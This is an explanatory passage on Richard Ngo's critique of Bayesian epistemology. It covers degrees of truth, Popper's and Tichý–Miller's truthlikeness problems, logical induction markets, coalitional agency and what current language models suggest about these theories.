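Demski, who had defended fuzzy truth, did not accept replacing propositions with models. The programs in Solomonoff induction are models, but they consist of bits, and "bit 37 is a 1" is a proposition, even if it means little by itself. If people understand the world through differential equations, those equations are propositions too. Demski thought that anyone who really abandoned propositions would have to abandon formal theories as well, because people commonly understand mathematics in terms of propositions.

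Ngo answered that he is happy to use propositions to describe a model, but objects to using them for complicated parts of the world. There he would rather say "model X describes this well", a claim that is almost never entirely true or false. He noticed "some tension" in this position as he wrote, because most models come with a mapping from their parts to the world. That mapping produces propositions about reality, such as "the real temperature is approximately the value of this variable".

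He then suggested a middle position between two extremes. At one extreme, every unit of belief is a precise claim about the world and combines freely with all the others. At the other, as in Solomonoff induction, the units are connected to the world only through their predictions and don't combine at all. Ngo admitted that he hadn't fully defined this spectrum even in his own head. Demski was no longer sure where they disagreed, but still thought Ngo had overstated his case in the essay. Cubefox had already pointed out why it matters whether beliefs combine: people can apply "and", "or" and "not" to propositions, but hardly to models. It isn't clear, for example, what the negation of a sphere would be.

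A commenter called Archimedes found a simpler way to keep true-or-false claims. "The Earth is a sphere" usually becomes plainly true or false once you specify what you care about, such as whether every point on the surface is within some margin of a fixed distance from the centre. If that distance is 6,371 kilometres, the claim is true for a margin of 0.4% and false for 0.1%. Bayesians can have credences in claims like these, so they can say how well a model fits without giving up ordinary truth. Ngo replied that a sphere and an ellipsoid are wrong about the Earth in different ways, and that scientists mostly study such differences to come up with a new model that combines the benefits of both. He may well be right about how science works, but his reply supports his complaint that Bayesians can't explain where hypotheses come from, not his claim that truth comes in degrees.

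Kaarel, another commenter, objected that Ngo had conflated two meanings of "model". A logician's model is a fixed mathematical structure that gives every term in a language something to refer to. A mental model is more like an analogy. For example, to use the angle of the sun to work out how far you are from the North Pole, you treat the situation as a problem about a rotating sphere and a distant point. A mental model can even have rules that no mathematical object satisfies, and Kaarel suggested that physicists' calculations with infinities in quantum field theory might be an example. Ngo later doubted that he should have explained his view through mathematical logic, and said that Kaarel's critique deserved "a substantive response".

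Kaarel seems to be right. The seven-point plane satisfies its axioms perfectly, so it can't illustrate a model that fits the world only roughly. The sphere does, and Ngo could have made his argument without the logic.

Philosophers have also attacked the semantic view itself. Halvorson argues that a theory can't simply be a class of mathematical models, because equivalent theories can have different kinds of models. For example, Werner Heisenberg formulated quantum mechanics with matrices, and Erwin Schrödinger formulated it with waves. The two versions are equivalent, but an algebra of matrices doesn't have the same structure as a space of wave functions.

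Counting theories as the same whenever they have equally many models can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose one theory has infinitely many unrelated yes-or-no questions and no axioms, and a second adds a statement *q* and the rule that if *q* is true, the answer to all the original questions is yes. Both have the same infinite number of models, but they differ because *q* settles every question at once, which no single sentence of the first theory can do.

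Ngo doesn't need to identify theories with classes of models, so he can accept all this. *What Scientific Theories Could Not Be (Halvorson)* (2012), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, raises a more troubling objection, that a model isn't the kind of thing that can be true. A sphere is neither true nor false, although the claim that it represents the Earth can be either. The post adds that nobody has precisely defined what it means for a structure to represent the world. If Ngo wants to say that one model represents the world *better* than another, he needs a definition that allows for degrees.

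### Popper's definition and its failure

The degrees of truth that people use for vague words don't measure how close a claim is to the truth. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness*, Alan is exactly 179 centimetres tall. "Alan is exactly 178 centimetres tall" isn't vague and is clearly false, but it is very close to the truth. Philosophers call this closeness *truthlikeness* or *verisimilitude*. Truthlikeness also differs from probability. "The solar system has at least zero planets" is certain to be true, yet it tells you almost nothing about how many there are. "The solar system has nine planets" is false but much closer to the whole truth, which is that there are eight.

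Popper was the first to attempt a definition, in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). He divided the logical consequences of a theory A into the true ones, A_T, and the false ones, A_F. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if

$$B_T \subseteq A_T \quad \text{and} \quad A_F \subseteq B_F$$

and at least one of the two pairs of sets is not equal. In other words, A must have all of B's true consequences and no false consequences that B lacks, and must do better than B in at least one of these respects.

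In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) sets out the proof in two short parts. Let A be "there are exactly nine planets" and B "there are exactly nine billion planets".

Suppose first that A has a true consequence *a* that B lacks, such as "there are fewer than a hundred planets". Since A is false, it also has some false consequence *f*, such as "there are exactly nine planets". A therefore entails "*a* and *f*", which is false. B doesn't entail "*a* and *f*", since it would then entail *a*. So A also has a false consequence that B lacks.

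Now suppose that A avoids one of B's false consequences, *g*, such as "there are more than a million planets". The statement "if *f*, then *g*" then means "if there are exactly nine planets, there are more than a million", which logicians count as true because *f* is false. B entails this statement because B entails *g*. A doesn't, because A entails *f* and would then have to entail *g* as well. So A lacks one of B's true consequences. Whichever way A improves on B, it does worse in the other respect, so Popper's definition can't rank nine planets above nine billion.

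If we compare only the true consequences of theories, as Popper was tempted to do, any false theory counts as closer to the truth when somebody adds to it, however foolish the addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) points out that "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would count as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Other philosophers have tried to count only *relevant* consequences and leave out contrived ones like "if *f*, then *g*". This avoids the proof, but what counts as relevant depends on the language people use to state the theory.

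### Hot, rainy and windy

Tichý suggested counting a theory's errors instead of its consequences. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cold, rainy, windy" has one error and "cold, dry, still" has three, so the first is closer to the truth.

Miller replied by describing the same weather in different words. Call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is hot if and only if it is rainy, meaning that it is either both or neither. Call it "Arizonan" if it is hot if and only if it is windy. The true weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, and the number of errors changes:

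| Forecast | Errors in the original words | The same forecast in Miller's words | Errors in Miller's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The forecast that was best in the original vocabulary is worst in Miller's. We have no logical reason to dismiss Miller's words as artificial, because someone who grew up with them could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

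This is a serious problem for Ngo, who turned to models because rewording a sentence can change how true it seems. Each of these forecasts is a complete model of a small world, but rewording it still changes its score. Similarly, matrix mechanics and wave mechanics are equivalent, but they could get different scores on a measure that compares their structure with the world's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. The first is that some words pick out real divisions in nature and others don't, and that science gradually discovers which do. The second is that the two vocabularies don't express the same propositions, because a possibility is partly defined by which other possibilities are close to it. Under the second reply, two groups of forecasters could respond to the same evidence with matching forecasts, yet one group would be near the truth and the other far from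 it. To avoid this, we have to say that some vocabularies are better than others, which is the first reply. Ngo could reasonably accept the first reply, since choosing good variables is a large part of constructing a good model. But he would then need an account of what makes variables good before he could measure how true a model is.

Even people who agree on which words to use have trouble scoring claims that leave something open. One method takes the average number of errors over all the possibilities that a claim allows. By this method, "it is hot or dry" scores 1.5, the same as "it is hot or not hot", although only the first gives true information about the weather. The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto instead adds up the errors over all the possibilities and averages this total with the number of errors in the best one. His method rewards informative truths, but it ranks "cold, dry and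 still" (3) closer to the truth than "cold and dry" (3.5), even though "still" is a third mistake.

### Judging a model by its predictions

Machine-learning researchers have a measure that they can actually calculate. They score a model by its *loss*, a number that is higher the worse its predictions are. As Ngo notes, the loss depends heavily on the data they choose. Take two models of the height of the ground, a smooth sphere and a contour map on flat paper. At a ski resort the map wins easily, because the Earth's curvature lowers the ground by only about 8 centimetres over the first kilometre, while the sphere leaves out the mountain. Over an ocean crossing the sphere wins. This is fine as a measure of usefulness, which does vary from task to task, but Ngo wanted to say that the sphere is closer to the truth, whatever anyone is using it for. (He thought that the wealth of the traders in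 logical induction might be a more promising measure.)

Mark Xu, commenting on the essay, tentatively suggested measuring how true a model is by how much random noise you must add to its predictions to get the lowest loss. For example, the claim that a shop is 500 metres away would become a spread of distances centred on 500. A good model would also include information about where it fails, so Newton's mechanics would include an instruction to add more noise for very fast objects.

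This doesn't solve Miller's problem, because the noise depends on how we word the predictions, even though the predictions themselves don't. Suppose we give each forecast a 10% chance of being wrong about each of "hot", "rainy" and "windy", independently. "Cold, rainy, windy" then gives the actual weather a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1%, and "cold, dry, still" gives it 0.1%. If we apply the same noise to "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan", the two numbers swap. Records from many days could help us choose between the two vocabularies. If errors about heat and rain turn out to be independent, for example, then noise in the original words will fit the records better. That gives some substance to the idea that science can discover the right vocabulary, but the answer again depends on which data we collect.

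### The chance of being closest to the truth

Bayesian statisticians face a version of this problem in their daily work. Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, gives the example of a formula that relates the maximum wind speed Y of a tropical storm to its minimum pressure X:

$$Y = \alpha(1010 - X)^n + \varepsilon$$

Statisticians estimate α and n from data, with ε as the error term. The formula rests on physically impossible assumptions, so they know in advance that it is false for every choice of α and n. If a probability measures how likely something is to be *true*, the axioms require them to give every version of the formula a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule could never raise. In practice, they still give the versions ordinary probabilities.

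Vassend proposes reading these numbers as the probability that a hypothesis is the *closest to the truth* of those under consideration. He takes a second reading from the philosopher Jan Sprenger, in which they are the probabilities the hypotheses would have if one of them were true. He argues that each reading can be translated into the other. Niiniluoto (2022), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, calls the intuition basically correct but says the technical details need correction.

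In a comment on Ngo's essay, Jesse Clifton mentioned Vassend's proposal but doubted that anyone had a reason to base decisions on such probabilities. Ngo called both readings "clearly bad", because the second-best hypothesis might score arbitrarily badly. He is right that they don't measure degrees of truth. Suppose you know that there are eight planets and are comparing the hypotheses that there are nine, ten or nine billion. Nine is certain to be the closest, so it gets a probability of 1. Ten and nine billion both get 0, although ten is nearly as good as nine. But Vassend only wanted his reading to explain what statisticians' probabilities mean, and it can still do that.

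A Bayesian can answer Ngo's objection by using Niiniluoto's idea of *expected* truthlikeness. This is the average of how close a hypothesis would be to the truth in each possible case, weighted by your credence in that case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* explains that a hypothesis you know to be false can then score higher than some you know to be true. Suppose you are sure that a distant star has either eight or ten planets and think both equally likely. "Nine" is certainly false and can't be the closest of the three, but it will be off by exactly one. "Eight" will be off by either zero or two, so its expected error is also one.

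This allows for partly true models while keeping ordinary credences in claims that are either true or false. However, it requires a way to measure closeness, and Miller's example shows that such a measure is hard to find. It also requires a credence for every possible case, so the truth must already be among the cases considered.

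## Markets of competing models, and what they suggest about AI agents

By 10 June 2026, Ngo had published *Towards a Formal Scientific Epistemology*, a follow-up to his essay. He wants to describe scientific reasoning as precisely as Bayesians describe Bayesian reasoning, and he now thinks logical induction is a major step towards this goal. In 2024 he had criticised logical induction in passing for giving credences to propositions. He now calls that criticism "pretty off-base", because logical induction also gives something like degrees of truth to something like models. The models are programs that place bets, and their degrees of truth are their wealth.

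### How the market works

Scott Garrabrant and other researchers developed logical induction for reasoners who haven't had time to work out everything that follows from what they know. According to LessWrong's *Logical Induction*, the theory counts beliefs as good if it is computationally difficult to win bets against them. The market runs day by day:

1. New programs, called traders, enter with a starting budget. Every program that runs in polynomial time (roughly, every reasonably fast one) enters eventually.
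2. Each trader buys or sells tickets on whichever claims it chooses. A ticket pays a dollar if the claim is eventually proved.
3. The market sets prices at which the traders as a group can gain almost nothing, however the claims turn out. These prices are the day's credences.
4. Successful traders grow richer, which gives them more power to move prices.

Suppose that nobody has yet computed some distant digits of π, and that for each one, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7 trades at 20 cents. A trader that expects all ten digits to be equally common can sell a ticket on each of 1,000 digits. It collects $200 and should pay out only about $100. It can use its profits to sell more tickets, until the price falls to about 10 cents.

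Other traders make money without knowing anything about the subject. If "A or B" costs 50 cents and A alone costs 60, a trader can buy the first ticket and sell the second. It keeps 10 cents, and whenever it owes a dollar on A, the ticket it bought also pays a dollar. This is a Dutch book, except that the bookmaker is part of the reasoner. Such traders gradually push the prices towards the probability axioms.

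Ngo points out several ways in which traders are like scientific theories and unlike Bayesian hypotheses. At any time, most traders are not yet under consideration. Those under consideration can specialize in surprising predictions and ignore everything else. One commenter's example was the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. Traders also aren't mutually exclusive, so a reasoner can rely on many in different fields, and none has to be the whole truth. This avoids the assumption of realizability, which the essay attacked.

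But the market still needs propositions. Traders can bet only on claims that something will eventually settle, such as theorems or, in the version Ngo imagines for science, future observations. If everyone had been uploaded, it would still be unclear whether to pay out on "humanity will be extinct in 100 years". Logical induction gives Ngo a way to include partly true models, but it doesn't affect his argument about vague sentences.

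### What a theory of science would still need

Ngo lists four gaps between logical induction and science, and says that Demski had already touched on many of them.

Logical induction and Solomonoff induction treat *old evidence* differently. Astronomers had long known about the oddity in Mercury's orbit, yet Einstein's explanation of it counted strongly in favour of general relativity. Logical induction would have given it no weight, because traders earn money only by predicting new evidence. Solomonoff induction treats old and new evidence alike. Ngo thinks science is right to fall between the two, because old evidence can support a theory, but scientists may have designed the theory to fit it.

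Solomonoff induction avoids this danger because it penalizes longer programs, so adding a bit to fit the old data raises a program's posterior weight only if it more than doubles the probability of those data. Scientists can't apply this penalty mechanically, because their theories are stored in "a big messy neural network", the brain, and they can hide complexity in the extra assumptions needed to derive a prediction. Ngo suggests that traders could learn to be wary of latecomers that claim credit for old successes, much as dealers in financial markets protect themselves against customers who may know more than they do. But it isn't clear how to calculate what a latecomer would have earned. Its bets would have changed the prices, so one would apparently have to rerun the whole market.

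Another gap is between bets and models. The trader that exploits the price of "A or B" makes no prediction about A or B alone, and scientists have no standard way to turn a theory into bets. Using wealth to measure truth therefore runs into Miller's problem, because the same theory can make or lose money depending on which tickets a trader buys. In Miller's example, the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Suppose every ticket costs 50 cents. A trader who forecasts "cold, rainy, windy" and buys a ticket on each word wins two of the three bets and gains 50 cents. If the trader instead states the same forecast as "cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan" and buys those tickets, the trader loses all three bets and $1.50.

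Ngo hopes to show that almost all wealth eventually goes to traders with a particular strategy, and suggests Kelly betting, which maximizes the long-run growth of a bettor's money. If every trader bet this way, wealth would have a surprising property. A Kelly bettor with wealth *w* who gives an event probability *p*, when the market price is *m*, ends up with

$$w' = w \times \frac{p}{m}$$

if the event happens. Suppose two traders have $50 each, and one gives rain a probability of 80% and the other 40%. The price at which their bets balance is 60 cents. If it rains, the first trader ends up with $66.67 and the second with $33.33. This is Bayes' rule with money in place of credence, since a Bayesian who began with equal credence in the two forecasters would now have credences of two thirds and one third. When traders bet on everything in this way, then, wealth measures what a Bayesian already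 had. Logical induction differs from Bayesianism mainly because its traders can stay silent, enter late and bet in other ways.

The third gap concerns *improving theories*. The market tries programs in order of simplicity, whereas scientists usually modify an existing theory. The new version keeps most of the credit for the old one's predictions. Ngo considers letting traders influence which programs enter next, donate wealth to their successors or invest in one another. He is unsure whether these would be important innovations or details that were rightly left out of the original theory.

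This gap is the most damaging for Ngo's programme, because his main complaint about Bayesians also applies to logical induction. Like Solomonoff induction, it just runs through programs one after another. It is computable and doesn't need the right theory at the outset, but it explains Einstein's invention of general relativity no better than Solomonoff induction does.

The last gap is between wealth and truth. If a theory with a wealth of 100 splits into ten near-copies, each has only 10, though none is less true than the original. Counting the copies as one cluster raises the same problem for clusters. A trader can also gain wealth by disagreeing with the market, even when most of its beliefs are false. Suppose tickets on ten claims sell for 90 cents each and pay a dollar if the claim is true, and eight of the claims are true. A trader that thinks all ten are false can sell one ticket on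 each for a total of $9, pay out $8 and make a dollar. A trader that thinks all ten are true loses a dollar by buying them, despite being right about eight.

Ngo responds by asking what we want degrees of truth for. He suggests that a model's degree of truth should determine how far we trust it over habits, intuitions and traditions that have worked in the past. If our best theories of something are poor, we should stick with what has worked, and if they are very close to the truth, we should follow them even when they imply doing something strange. Ten near-copies of a model could all deserve the same trust, which solves the problem of splitting. But this explains how to use a degree of truth, not how to measure one, and Ngo says he can't yet pin down the difference between acting on a model and acting without one.

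A commenter who broadly agreed with Ngo made a more technical objection. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed limits how much each trader can lose, but it divides the budget among traders arbitrarily, and almost any other division would work. It also has to run every trader every day and never drops one for having too little money. If so, a trader's budget is weak evidence of how true its model is. The commenter recommended a related theory, bounded rational inductive agents (BRIAs), in which hypotheses bid for control over decisions and those that go broke drop out. Ngo had already used that theory in his work on agents.

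### An agent made of agents

In March 2025, after leaving OpenAI to work independently, Ngo published a sketch of a theory of intelligent agency. He wanted an alternative to the expected utility maximizer, an agent with one set of credences and one scale of values (its utility function) that picks the action with the best average result. He thinks this account works well for one-off choices among fixed options, but badly for agents that learn new concepts.

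When an agent's concepts change, its goals change along with its beliefs. *Coalitional agency*, an earlier post by Ngo, gives the example of a medieval believer whose main goal is to get their soul into heaven. If they conclude that souls and heaven don't exist, they have to drop the goal or find a reasonable substitute, such as avoiding torture while alive. Agents also learn many habits by trial and error before they have any idea why the habits work, so it is artificial to derive the resulting actions from beliefs and goals.

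Ngo proposes that an intelligent agent is a coalition of subagents that cooperate and compete, and that each subagent may also be a coalition. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described the mind similarly in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Ngo hopes that one theory could cover parts of a mind, people, companies and countries.

His argument against utility maximizers starts with two of them, Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible and decide to merge into one agent. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, under assumptions that look reasonable, the merged agent's utility must be a weighted average of theirs:

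$$U = w \times \text{Alice's cake} + (1 - w) \times \text{Bob's cake}$$

If *w* is above one half, Alice gets all the cake, and if it is below one half, Bob does. At exactly one half, the merged agent is indifferent, so the smallest bribe could sway it. Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin, but an expected utility maximizer can't prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes. The loser of the toss would also want to break the deal.

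One commenter replied that Alice and Bob should be happy with such a deal if they value every cake equally. Suppose they share $12, and cakes will cost $1 for one of them and $2 for the other, with each equally likely to get the lower price. If they divide the money equally, each gets either six cakes or three, an average of 4.5. If they spend it all on cakes for whoever gets the lower price, each gets either twelve or none, an average of six. If they value each extra cake less than the one before, a weighted average will divide the cakes between them anyway.

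Ngo accepted all this but said the deal fails under slightly less ideal conditions. Each party has a reason to lie about the costs, and whoever learns that they will get nothing has a reason to defect. He prefers procedures in which the parties do best by following the rules, such as "I cut, you choose".

Another commenter argued that two merging AIs would reject any merger if a different one was better for both, and that the mergers that remain produce expected utility maximizers, sometimes after a coin toss. This is a strong argument if the two AIs have the same beliefs. If they disagree about the future, both may expect to gain by betting influence over the merged agent on whose predictions are right. The AI researcher Andrew Critch analyzed this case, and Ngo cites his result to support the idea that bargaining leads to something like a prediction market. The merged agent's values then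 shift as the bets are settled, so it doesn't have one fixed scale of values.

Ngo's coalition would set its beliefs through a prediction market like the one in logical induction, and choose its actions by auction. It couldn't use the prediction market for both, because a trader can profit by predicting one part of a complicated plan, but carrying out the plan requires coordinating every part. In the auction, as in the theory of BRIAs, subagents would bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward, so none would have a reason to bid more than it expects to earn.

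Neither mechanism can settle disagreements about values, since no later observation shows who was right. Ngo suggests settling these by a vote in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes, which encourages compromise. If two subagents each have half the votes and value their own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0, voting for their favourites gives each an expected value of 0.5. They do better by both voting for a compromise that each values at 0.7. But subagents may start from extreme positions to win bigger concessions.

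Ngo conjectures that utility maximizers bargaining over how to make decisions would often arrive at a system like this, but he describes the work as vague and tentative. One difficulty is explaining what would hold a coalition together. In *Coalitional agency*, he asks why an agent would keep bargains made by an earlier, more ignorant version of itself. He tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can't expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now.

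Ngo himself drew part of the connection between this theory and the rejection of Bayesianism. His 2024 essay notes that traders can interact strategically, which makes them more like agents than typical models are, and his March 2025 post uses logical induction to describe how subagents combine their predictions. Wyeth, rather than Ngo, matched the subagents to the essay's "models". One theory could be right and the other wrong, because an agent could judge models by degrees of truth and still pursue a single goal.

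### Wyeth's defence of the single agent

Wyeth heard Ngo present the theory at a conference on agent foundations and, at Ngo's request, posted a reply under the essay. He objected that if every agent consists of subagents, the division never ends. Ngo answered that it ends with subagents whose tasks are so simple that they don't need new concepts. One such subagent might try to pick up a cup within the next second, with a utility of 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking it over.

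Wyeth also pointed to useful agents that have no subagents. A basic chess engine searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula. A more general example is MC-AIXI-CTW, which learned to play a variety of games from scratch. It approximates AIXI, an ideal agent that combines Solomonoff induction with the pursuit of reward. These examples refute the claim that every agent is a coalition. But Ngo's more interesting claim is about agents that have to invent concepts in difficult domains, and simple games don't test that claim.

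Wyeth still thinks agents should be judged against AIXI, whatever their parts. He expects evolution or training to turn the members of any successful coalition into components of a machine with one purpose. His example is the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms that specialize in floating, stinging, digesting or reproducing. The colony acts so much like a single animal that an observer can mostly ignore its parts. But the organisms all grow from one fertilized egg and share the same genes, so they have little to bargain over. The example shows that parts with a common interest can act as one, but it leaves open what happens when their interests conflict.

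Wyeth added that a coalition could collapse if its members simply picked a leader at random. Ngo replied that a random leader is far from the best deal available to them. He granted that coalitions are unstable in the way that countries often fall into dictatorship, but said that those countries tend to be overtaken by others that don't. (Another commenter thought this would last only until AI could replace most human labour.)

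Ngo agrees that AIXI and coalitions would behave alike at the limit of perfect planning. The chess program Stockfish can ignore ordinary chess wisdom because it has calculated so many lines of play. An agent that plans less well needs a way for one of its parts to object that a clever plan will probably fail, even if that part can't criticise the plan in the plan's own terms. Ngo thinks AIXI will become relevant again only when agents can plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish does in chess, a level he places well beyond superintelligence.

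Wyeth then asked whether a coalition is just a good way to build something that approximates an agent with beliefs and goals, which he would find pretty plausible. Ngo said no, because nobody knows what it means to approximate such an agent when the existing theory leaves out how it learns new concepts. This applies the essay's objection about missing hypotheses to agents. The objection is stronger than Ngo's case for coalitions, because an account of how agents learn concepts might not involve bargaining at all.

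In a later update, Wyeth accepted much of the complaint. He was increasingly convinced that Bayesianism "is not a complete theory of intelligence" and might not be the best foundation for research on agents. He had come to see Bayesian learning as one of several ways to combine the advice of experts when the truth is not among the hypotheses. He saw logical induction as an extreme case of methods whose experts can be silent on some questions. He was still not convinced that coalitional agency was the right direction.

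### What current AI systems show

Soru (2026), in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, cites research finding that current language models' probability judgments violate the axioms of probability and that their updating falls far short of Bayes' rule. Soru concludes, contrary to Ngo, that AI systems need propositions with stable meanings and credences that obey the axioms. For example, a vision system might give 90% to "this is a cup" but only 60% to "this is a container", which is inconsistent because every cup is a container. Soru would add a layer that corrects these numbers.

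Such inconsistencies don't support Ngo's theory either. They count against the idea that these models already contain an efficient prediction market, as well as against the idea that the models are Bayesians. In an efficient market, a trader would buy "container" at 60 cents, sell "cup" at 90 and keep the difference, and such trades would close the gap.

The evidence about preferences seems to favor the view of models as utility maximizers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and found that a single scale of values fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. But these were one-off choices between fixed options, where Ngo already grants that the theory works. A coalition that had settled its internal disagreements could also give consistent answers, so we can't infer a model's internal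 structure from its answers alone.

Wyeth also appealed to the design of AI systems. The best-performing ones didn't look like coalitions to him, and he said that mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of a network into many "experts", didn't seem worthwhile. That now looks wrong, because many leading open-weight models have adopted this general design to save computation. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word).

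Their success does little to support Ngo's view, though, because the experts don't bargain. A small part of the network, the router, scores the experts for each token, sends the token to a few of them and combines their outputs. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, mainly to improve the same predictions, so the experts have no separate goals to bargain over.
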